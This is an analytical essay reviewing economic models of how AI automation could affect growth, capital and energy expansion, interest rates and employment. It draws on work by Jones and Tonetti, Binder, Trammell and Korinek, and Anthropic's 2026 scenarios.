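At σ = ½ this is 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer, because 1/0.98 is about 1.02. The table gives the factor by which output rises for larger shares and other values of σ.

| Share of output in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
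|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The second row is their estimate for cognitive work, assuming it earns half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour. With their preferred σ of 0.3, AI that did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar result from Jones's published essay, a 19% gain when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives the same gain when σ is 0.2. If σ were 1, every entry in the table would be infinite.

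The small gains depend partly on the assumption that everything else stays fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. Suppose they all moved to the remaining human tasks, were as good at them as the people already there, and so doubled the labour in those tasks. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. Most of the gain would come from the extra workers in the slow tasks, as the theory predicts. This calculation leaves out how many office workers could become electricians, and how quickly.

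### Where past growth came from

The formula treats automation as a single event, but automation has been going on for centuries. To measure its contribution, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which either machines or people can do each task, and a firm automates a task once machines become the cheaper way to do it. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. In their accounting,

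productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (task growth of machines − task growth of people)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of capital and labour. "Task growth" is the rate at which machines or people get better at the tasks they already do. The baseline includes people's improvement plus everything unrelated to automation.

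Productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital earned 35% of income. By one estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Multiplying 0.35 by 3.6 gives about 1.3, so automation accounts for all of the growth and the baseline is slightly negative. People barely improved by this measure partly because the official figures already take out the effect of more schooling. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

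Productivity growth since 1950 has depended on automating new tasks as well as improving machines. If firms had kept to the tasks that machines already did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of that growth. Machines would have kept improving, but their share of income, which determines how much their improvement adds to growth, would have fallen towards zero. A steady supply of newly automated tasks kept that share up. By the paper's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

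Those percentages came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed tasks that each industry has needed throughout the period, then estimated the share of each task that machines did at intervals of about a decade. The paper calls this its "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The data would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and the explanation of past growth would lose most of its support.

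Jones and Tonetti also warn that their numbers may change, and the numbers have already changed. In January 2026 they put the gap at 5 points or more. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that automation explained around half of past growth. The 3.6 points and the 87% come from the 29 March version.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, the model adds research, funded by a fixed share of output. Research produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks in production and in research, which leads to more output and more ideas. This feedback is weakened because ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same pace takes eight times as much research spending. People improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure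 the authors chose "via introspection".

They run the simulation twice, once with machines improving as fast as they have across private business as a whole, and once as if every machine in the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in task growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
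| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |

On the slower path, the acceleration is hard to notice for decades. By 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than they would have been without it.

Growth in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, output grows explosively, though Balsinde puts the wait at roughly two centuries on the slower path. If about 3% of tasks always need a person, growth speeds up for a long while and then falls back to around 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. On the slower path, an economist watching GDP for 75 years could not tell which of the three cases was under way.

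The middle case is also very sensitive to a number called Φ, which works much like r in the equation for research. Growth is explosive if Φ is above 1. Below 1, growth in income per person settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate. In the slower calibration, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, so income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90 the rate would be 9%, and at 0.98 it would be 49%. Nobody can measure Φ to two decimal places, but the economy approaches its final rate so slowly that the differences hardly show for the next few decades.

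With machines that improve like computers, Φ is about 2.06 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The plain power-law equation, starting from 4.2% growth with the same Φ, reaches infinity in 23 years, whereas the full simulation, which starts in 2020, takes nearly 40. The paper attributes the slower pace to weak links. Since 4.2% is about twice the actual trend, anyone who believes in this path also has to start it in a later year.

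Jones's slides of 1 May 2026 update the March paper's results. The slower path barely changes, with marked growth rates of 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%, compared with 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% in March. Growth on the faster path, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", rises through 4.7% and 7.3% to 13.0%. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's reply to the paper, dates the 13% to 2040. Paths that head for infinity are prone to large revisions, and at the last point marked on both income charts, apparently 2050, income on this one goes from 7.4 times the old trend in March to 23.5 times in May.

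Jones thinks that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring forward its risks. A chain fails when one link breaks, so an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could do great damage in the wrong hands, for example by helping someone hack the financial system.

### A low ceiling reached quickly

A bottleneck that limits the total gain in output can still allow very fast growth for a decade, because it doesn't determine how long the gain takes. If σ is ½, unlimited amounts of the tasks behind 90% of output would make the economy at most ten times larger, because the tasks behind the other 10% hold it back. Spread over 50 years, a tenfold gain is growth of 4.7% a year. Over five years, it is 58% a year, well above the usual threshold for explosive growth. One of the main arguments in Erdil and Besiroglu's review is that rapid automation could produce a massive rise in output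 within a short period, even if the rise then stops.

The surge would probably be uneven. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth another 18% of the original output each year, reaching 90% after five years.

| Year | Share automated | Output, σ = 0.5 | Growth | Output, σ = 0.3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.22 | 22% | 1.09 | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.56 | 28% | 1.21 | 11% |
| 3 | 54% | 2.17 | 39% | 1.39 | 15% |
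| 4 | 72% | 3.57 | 64% | 1.73 | 24% |
| 5 | 90% | 10.0 | 180% | 2.68 | 55% |

Automation proceeds at a steady pace, but growth accelerates every year because each batch of automated tasks removes a larger share of what still holds output back. At the end of year four, a forecaster would see growth rates of 22%, 28%, 39% and 64% and could easily fit a curve that reaches infinity a year or two later. Growth in year five would seem to support that forecast. In year six, if AI can't do any of the remaining tasks, growth drops to the rate at which those tasks improve, perhaps 0.5% a year.

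The tenfold figure should be treated with caution because it depends heavily on σ, as the right-hand columns show. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the same automation multiplies output by only 2.7, which is average growth of 22% a year over five years or 2% a year over fifty. Even in the five-year case, growth passes 30% only in the last year. For growth to average at least 30% a year, the automation would have to be completed within about nine years if σ is 0.5, and in less than four if it is 0.3.

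The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of the automated tasks, but a hundredfold increase would already raise output 9.2 times at σ = ½. Even that increase would require machines, buildings and electricity, and the formula doesn't include the time needed to provide them.

### Is the assumed automation too slow?

The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and disagrees with Jones and Tonetti almost entirely about one input, the date at which robots can do general physical work as well as an ordinary person. The blogger puts it around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. Halving the remaining human tasks would take about 41 years at that simulation's starting rate of 1.7% a year and 17 years at the computer industry's 4%, though both rates rise as the simulation goes on. Jones and Tonetti describe their two calibrations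 as extremes, but the fast one only matches the pace at which people automated the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, before today's AI existed. Both are much slower than the pace expected by someone who thinks machines will take over most of the remaining work within ten years.

The evidence for such a fast change is much better for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's time horizons and claims that the pattern "generalizes to physical tasks", but a good score on mostly software tasks is weak evidence that AI can rewire an old building. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep that job for several decades, along with running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the American defence research agency held a race for them in 2005.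 But self-driving cars are only one technology, and developers spent most of those years without the general-purpose learning systems that optimists are counting on.

Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right about human labour, because if machines can do every task, including making more machines, nothing has to wait for a person who improves by 0.5% a year. But σ still matters for whatever is scarce after that. Bayesian Investor expects, in the same post, that energy will limit growth after 2030. Conversable Economist adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Scarce copper or farmland can cap output just as human labour can, although the cap may be much higher.

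Another objection is that the model leaves out innovation aimed at bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's equations have a single stock of ideas, and each new idea improves every task according to a fixed formula. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms have intense incentives to direct innovation at whatever holds them back. Jones explains why in his own slides, where he notes that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. This seems the best of the objections, but the incentive isn't new. Care, teaching and building have been getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods for generations, which has given inventors a strong reason to improve them, but the results have been modest. AI would have to make such tasks easier to improve, not just more profitable to improve.

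Coey also points out other omissions. The model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it leaves out the loop in which AI improves AI. It also has no separate category for AI workers, whose number could grow quickly with investment. And the parameters for how research turns into ideas come from decades when people did the research. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, those parameters may change, which would be a structural break in the equation that drives the forecast. Coey concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build into a model. Until somebody builds them in, it is hard to say how much difference they would make, since some could matter a lot and others might be held back by the same weak links.

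### What past data can show about σ

The choice of σ = 0.3 rests mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of those studies with a mean estimate of 0.3 and more recent work with values from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Bayesian Investor reports that the later version of the paper uses 0.2.

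The other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. In American private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen as computers became cheap and plentiful. Its decline is consistent with a σ below 1.

The fall in computers' share of income is good evidence that σ is below 1, but the size of the fall is very weak evidence for 0.3. Suppose the tasks that computers do had grown a thousandfold relative to total output since 2000, as they would by doubling every two years for twenty years. With a fixed set of tasks and σ = 0.3, the formula for income shares implies that computers' share should have fallen by a factor of about ten million. A fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would instead require a σ of about 0.95. Computers probably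 kept taking over new tasks, which pushed their share back up. This fits the theory well, but it makes the observed fall the small difference between two very large effects, so nobody can work out σ from it without an independent measure of the new tasks.

A forecast of rapid automation also uses σ far outside the range of the data. The production function assumes that σ stays the same however unbalanced the economy becomes, but most estimates come from changes in relative costs of a few per cent a year. They don't show whether σ would stay the same if a third of all tasks became nearly free. σ could also depend on how much time people have to adapt. A hospital that suddenly gets unlimited diagnoses will still have the same wards and nurses a year later, but over twenty years its managers could redesign it to need fewer of both. σ would then be lower in a five-year surge than in data that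 cover decades, and the ceiling would be lower when the economy was approaching it fastest. However, AI might also find ways around scarce tasks much sooner than people have, which would raise σ. No large economy has changed this fast, so the historical estimates can't show which effect would be stronger.

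## How fast capital, energy supply and finance can expand

Even if AI could do nearly every task, somebody would still have to build the machines, buildings and power stations that it needs. Growth models track this with a simple equation:

growth rate of capital = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

In a rich economy, capital is worth roughly three years of output, and about 5% of that capital wears out each year. If people save and invest 25% of output, capital grows by 3.3% a year. If they save and invest 70%, it grows by 18%. Even if they consumed nothing, it would grow by only 28%, below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Output would grow more slowly than capital. If capital earns a third of income, and the workforce and technology stay the same, 18% more capital raises output by only about 6%, and further additions raise it by less.

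For capital to grow by 30% a year with a saving rate of 25%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 of output a year, more than four times as much as now. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on a different kind of capital, which needs no workers and can make more of itself.

### Machines that make machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an economy in which machines can replace workers completely. Output is then AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the output per machine and per worker. If output consists of machines, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Capital then grows at the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. If A is 1 and depreciation is 5% a year, capital grows 20% a year when 25% of output is saved, and 65% a year when 70% is saved.

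This growth does not require new ideas. It is exponential if technology (A) stays fixed and superexponential if A keeps rising. But if natural resources in fixed supply, such as land, always earn 5% of income, steady technological progress makes output grow only exponentially. The long-run growth rate is still 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times in an economy where labour is also fixed and capital earns a third of income.

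Estimates of A start from how quickly capital pays for itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, note that American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. They expect AI to shorten this to a year or less by managing production better. Their other estimate assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 each. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, so they raise the doubling time to about a year. They call these estimates rough, and elsewhere in the note they expect initial doublings to take "a few years". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar return of 200% a year and considers a doubling time of months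 possible.

The robot calculation values the robot's work at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. A billion robots would end that scarcity. The manufacturing estimate avoids this problem but leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He uses this data to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with existing production methods. The table adds his corrections for round-the-clock factory operation and realistic maintenance one at a time. The figures, converted here into yearly percentages, come from his series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

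| Correction added | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free, all output reinvested | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 101% | 1.0 year |
| Time to build | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 2.2 years |

These rates are far above the 28% from the accumulation equation, mainly because the economy's makeup is different. Much of today's capital is houses, shops and offices, which don't help build machines. On Binder's fastest path, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and factories also run for more hours.

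Today's economy would first have to change its composition. In the second post of the series, machinery and metal production double within months, but utilities, mainly electricity, take about four years to double. The next doubling takes roughly two years. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed this up, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster, so the extra money would mostly raise the price of machine tools.

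Readers of the first post objected that advanced chips could be the real bottleneck. Binder thinks this unlikely because chips are a small part of the capital required, but he concedes that a larger sector in his data could be hiding the problem. A sector's average can mask a long wait for one indispensable machine. Binder makes a good case that growth of 30% or more is physically possible after full automation, but his calculation does not show when, or whether, robots will be able to do every job.

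### Time to build

A new factory uses up steel and labour long before it produces anything. Suppose all new capital takes τ years to start producing, and let i be yearly investment as a share of the capital already in use. The steady growth rate g then solves

g = i × e^(−gτ) − depreciation

The factor e^(−gτ) appears because the capital entering service today comes from investment decisions made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. The faster the growth, the smaller the economy was then relative to today. The table compares today's economy, where i is 8.3%, with a self-reproducing one, where i is 85%. Depreciation is 5% in both.

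| Delay before capital produces | Doubling time, today's economy | Doubling time, self-reproducing economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 22.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 24.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 29.0 years | 3.1 years |

A two-year delay lengthens the doubling time by about a sixth in today's economy but more than doubles it in the self-reproducing economy. A forecaster who estimated the effect of delays from data on slow growth would therefore think delays unimportant. If the average delay were longer than about four years, even the self-reproducing economy would grow by less than 30% a year.

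Builders can shorten some delays by paying more. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in AI to automation and output, includes it for all capital. For ordinary capital the total cost is

cost = I + aI²/(2K)

where I is the new capital installed in a year, K is the existing stock, and a is a constant with a default value of one year. Adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 5% more than the normal price, and adding 100% costs 50% more. Chips and data centres have a steeper formula, in which costs rise with roughly the fourth power of the rate of expansion. If its time constant is also one year, adding 10% costs 16% extra, and doubling the stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price.

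The formula gives investors a reason to start early and spread the work out, but it treats every delay as an added cost. *GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip factories as a reason for the steep cost curve, yet chips in the model come into use as soon as somebody pays for them. A planner in the model can always get more this year by spending more, while real factories may be unable to deliver at any price. The default for ordinary capital also rests partly on British data from 1970 to 2000, a period with no industry-wide doubling in a year.

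### The fastest expansions so far

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year. Over the same period, real GDP grew by 17% to 19% a year at its fastest. Even that pace depended on millions of unemployed people finding work and on the government diverting materials from civilian goods, such as cars. A single industry can double its output every year by taking inputs from other industries, but the whole economy cannot grow that way.

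Peacetime growth has been slower. Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of about two years for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars when demand was high, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy to get, but the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times present output, so production would reach the limit after about five doublings.

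The data centres, chip factories and power plants that AI needs take from months to years to complete. xAI had its first large data centre, in Memphis, running after about four months in 2024, using an existing factory building. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Chip factories take around two years. Power projects often take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection. AI could perhaps shorten the studies, permitting and queues that take up much of that time, but only if the authorities allow it. A company can also install its own generators on site, but it then has to wait for turbines.

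Because power stations have long lead times, the power available in three years depends largely on orders placed today by people who may not expect a boom. Fast growth is still possible, since many stations can be built at the same time.

### How long energy would last

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon growing demand would exhaust the Earth's energy. If yearly use starts at D and grows at a continuous rate r, a stock of size R lasts

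t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rR/D)

When energy use grows exponentially, the time until a fuel runs out rises only with the logarithm of the stock, so the size of the stock matters much less than the growth rate. By one estimate, all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of use, but only 34 years if use grew by 15% a year. The deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion, holds about 25 million times as much energy, but would last only 147 years at the same growth rate.

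Energy use could double about 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This would take about 300 years at 3% growth and 60 years at 15%. Waste heat from fusion or fossil fuels would cause trouble much sooner. After 27 years of 15% growth, it would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, on top of any greenhouse warming. Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit later, after 67 years of 15% growth, when the Earth would reach the boiling point of water.

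The arithmetic is correct, but these dates apply 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, to all the energy people use. By their own figures, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is less than 0.3% of all energy. If only AI's energy use grows by 15% a year, demand reaches the sunlight limit after about 100 years instead of 60. They also set the growth rate outside the model, so scarce or expensive energy doesn't slow demand in these calculations.

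Whether energy use follows economic growth depends on what the economy produces. World energy use grew by 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, while output grew by a little over 3%, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 1% a year. If output grew by 30% a year and efficiency kept improving at that pace, energy demand would still grow by about 29%. Growth from better software or medical advice might need far less energy, while Binder's economy of steel, machinery and construction might need more energy per dollar than today's. The assumption that energy use follows growth is therefore weak for an AI boom in general but fairly good for a boom in robots and factories.

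That kind of boom would bring seemingly remote resource limits much closer. Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, since people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the ground. If energy use doubled every year, though, it would match that sunlight in about 13 years. Oil would run short earlier. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, and that switching to solar or nuclear power at projected 2030 costs would cut the maximum growth rate by more than a third, before accounting for delays or consumption.

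### What a boom would do to interest rates

Somebody also has to pay for the construction by consuming less than they could. The usual formula for the return they require is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth rate of consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Impatience is how much less people value a benefit because it comes a year later, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, so they need a higher interest rate to do so. With 1% impatience and expected growth of 30%, the rate is 31% if θ is 1 and 61% if θ is 2. Most published estimates of θ are between 1 and 2. *GATE*'s defaults, 5% impatience and a θ of 1.45, give a rate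 of 48.5% at the same expected growth.

Investors will pay such rates only if capital earns them. If machines return 61% a year after depreciation, consumption can grow by 60% a year with θ at 1 but only 30% with θ at 2. The same robots could produce quite different growth rates depending on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep improving at a steady rate, reluctance to save can't stop the acceleration unless θ rises without limit as people get richer.

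High interest rates also change which projects are worth building. A dollar spent five years before a power station opens has to earn back $1.28 at an interest rate of 5%, but $3.86 at 31% and $10.82 at 61%. Investors would prefer projects that finish within months, even if they cost more or wear out sooner. A country could therefore run short of the assets that take longest to build.

Expecting a boom could slow investment before the boom begins. Suppose a household earns 100 now, expects to earn 50 later, and wants to consume the same amount in both periods. At a zero interest rate, it saves 25. If it learns that it will earn 150 later, it wants to borrow 25 instead. Until robots arrive and high returns reward saving, most capital earns its old return, so the household only has a reason to spend. In the accumulation equation, a fall in the saving rate from 25% to 20% halves the growth of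 capital, from 3.3% to 1.7% a year, and at 15% capital stops growing. The economy would then enter the boom with fewer power stations than if nobody had expected it.

Other motives work against this. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, and companies that expect high returns later may build early to avoid the rush. Trammell and Korinek conclude that the saving rate could move either way, partly because automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it.

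### Interest rates as a forecast

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if an expected boom raises interest rates, low rates should be evidence that investors don't expect one. An expected catastrophe would also raise rates, they add, because people who think they may die soon have less reason to save. A 1% yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as discounting the future by an extra percentage point a year. They also show that countries with higher real rates tend to grow faster afterwards. When they wrote, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded about 1.5% a year, so they concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

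The yield is a better test of a confident forecast than of a moderate one. Suppose growth is 2% for the next ten years and then either stays there or jumps to 30% for twenty years. With 1% impatience and θ at 1, the formula gives these yields on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A bond is worth far more if the boom never comes, so its price mostly reflects that case until investors are almost certain of a boom. Yields near 2% are hard to reconcile with investors being 90% sure of a boom. But investors could still see a 10% chance, because that would add less than half a point to yields, and government deficits or central banks often move yields by more. The 30-year real yield was about a point higher in 2025 than in early 2023, which alone is very weak evidence that investors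 changed their minds about AI.

The formula also tends to predict real interest rates that are too high. With 2% growth, 1% impatience and θ at 2, it predicts 5%, well above what safe bonds have usually paid. Economists have known about this gap for decades and often explain it by the value people place on safety. AI could increase that value. If most of the gains went to a few owners and everyone else feared for their wages, demand for safe bonds could rise and push yields down even while investors expected explosive growth.

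Traders may also be wrong. Anyone who expects a boom can bet on higher rates, and will profit early if other investors come to agree. If they don't, the bet may take years to pay off, and losses could force the trader out first. A trader who waits until the boom arrives collects the money when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least, and one who correctly expects extinction won't live to spend it.

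## How fast workers, institutions and people can adapt

Retraining, law-making, elections and schooling take about as long when the economy grows quickly as when it grows slowly, so more changes during each of them when growth accelerates. Companies can often pay builders to finish a factory sooner, but extra spending can't halve the time a child needs to finish school. In the 13 years between a child starting school at five and leaving at 18, the economy becomes about 30% larger at 2% annual growth and about six times as large at 15%.

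Suppose a law takes three years from first draft to taking effect. The example economy whose growth rate doubles every year would grow by 22% in that time if drafting began at the start of year 1, and to 3.6 times its size if drafting began at the start of year 4. Under steady 3% growth, the economy would grow by 9%. To keep growth during the process to 9%, lawmakers would have to finish in about five months at year 4's growth rate and about seven weeks at year 6's.

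The size of the economy is only a rough measure of how out of date a law would be. An economy that made 3.6 times as much of everything in the same way would need few new rules. But growth this fast would probably come from new technology that changes what people do for a living, so laws on work, tax and training would describe jobs that many people no longer had.

### A model of workers changing jobs

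In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues work out what would happen to American output and jobs by 2030 if AI took over office work at three different speeds. They don't estimate how likely each scenario is.

Their model divides workers into two groups. About 62% do cognitive work, which covers management, the professions, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, from builders to drivers, does work that AI leaves alone until 2030, because the model has no advanced robots. AI's effect on productivity is roughly the product of four numbers:

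- labour's share of income before AI
- the share of human tasks that AI can affect
- how often people actually use AI for those tasks
- the gain each time they use it

In the extreme scenario, these are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 by the start of 2030. The last is a logarithm and means that AI cuts the cost of a task by more than half. Their product is 0.144, close to the exact solution, which is a productivity gain of 13.4%. Output rises much more, by 32%, because AI does nine tenths of its tasks without a person and the country builds up 56% more capital than it otherwise would have.

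As AI takes over tasks, employers want fewer cognitive workers. They first stop replacing people who leave, then lay off any others they don't need. In normal times about 0.6% of cognitive workers leave each month, so employers can shrink their staff by roughly 7% a year without laying anyone off. A much faster decline would require many layoffs, especially since people leave their jobs less often when there are few others to go to.

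Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of past job changes that searching outside one's own group is 17% as effective as searching within it. In the extreme scenario, this falls to 4%, partly because so many people would be searching at once. On their survey's scale, that corresponds to a search of about 13 months instead of three.

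| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
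| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, describes a substantial scenario in which 2.5% of all workers lose their place in cognitive work by 2030 and 1.8% have already moved to other occupations. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* reports that in the extreme scenario, nearly 14% lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. AI displaces between five and six times as many people in the extreme scenario, but unemployment rises ten times as far above its normal 3.8%. This is partly because searching for a job is harder, and partly because the rest of the economy can't absorb people as fast as AI displaces them.

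The faster wages fall, the less of the damage takes the form of unemployment. The model assumes that the cognitive wage closes half the distance to its market-clearing level each year. If it adjusted at once, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would earn 42% less than without AI, but total unemployment would be only 3.1%. If it took seven years to close half the distance, their wages would be slightly higher than without AI, and unemployment would reach 15.2%. Nobody knows how fast wages would adjust to a shock like this one. Wages rarely fall for people who keep their jobs, but people who lose a job and change occupation often take large pay cuts.

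### Why the press reported a doubling in 4.5 years

At 15.4% a year, output doubles in 4.8 years. Anthropic's page gives 4.5 years, as do Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, and other readers of the page. The figures differ because the technical paper's growth rates are changes in the logarithm of GDP, according to a note in the paper. A logarithmic change of 15.4% is an ordinary increase of 16.6%, and at that rate output doubles in 4.5 years. The 15.4% growth takes place in 2029, since the paper measures it over the twelve months to the start of 2030.

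Neither figure means the economy would keep doubling at this pace. Korinek and colleagues assume S-shaped curves for what AI can do and how widely people use it. On those curves, the share of human work done with AI rises by about 5 percentage points in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 13 in 2029. The paper stops at 2029, but if the curves continued, the share would rise by 12 points in 2030, 9 in 2031 and 5 in 2032, because AI would be running out of cognitive work to take over. Growth would eventually slow unless robots or faster research sustained it. A forecaster who fitted an accelerating curve to 2027–2029 would miss that slowdown.

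### What the model leaves out

The model calculates what the economy could produce and assumes that somebody buys it. In reality, people who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to other people losing theirs. The model also leaves out government policy, business cycles, banks and financial disruption. In the extreme scenario, a bank that had lent to hundreds of thousands of office workers on the strength of their salaries would have a serious problem. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles to these omissions, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development.

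Lower demand and financial trouble would probably make growth slower and unemployment higher than in the table. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In this model, research raises the productivity of everything people do but doesn't automate any tasks. The pace of AI improvement is an assumption, so AI that speeds up AI research has no separate effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, which more than one outside reviewer thought too cautious.

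So the 15.4% mostly follows from the assumed speed of adoption and doesn't show that such speed is likely. The paper is more useful for showing how that speed would affect workers. The average wage is higher than without AI in all three scenarios, but total labour income in the extreme one is almost exactly the same as without AI, because workers receive a much smaller share of a much larger economy.

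Anthropic published the paper, employs Korinek and sells AI for the kind of work that the model automates. Large productivity gains would make its product look good, though a scenario with 12% unemployment is unlikely to help sell it. The model's starting point also depends partly on Anthropic's data, because the estimate of which tasks AI already affects comes from records of how people use Claude. Outside economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to have small effects, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated the effects already visible in the data.

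### How people judge accelerating growth

The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median respondent's answers imply growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. They asked which tasks AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then used the model to calculate growth from the answers. This was probably wiser than asking people to forecast growth directly, because experiments since the 1970s have found that people are very bad at compounding in their heads, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

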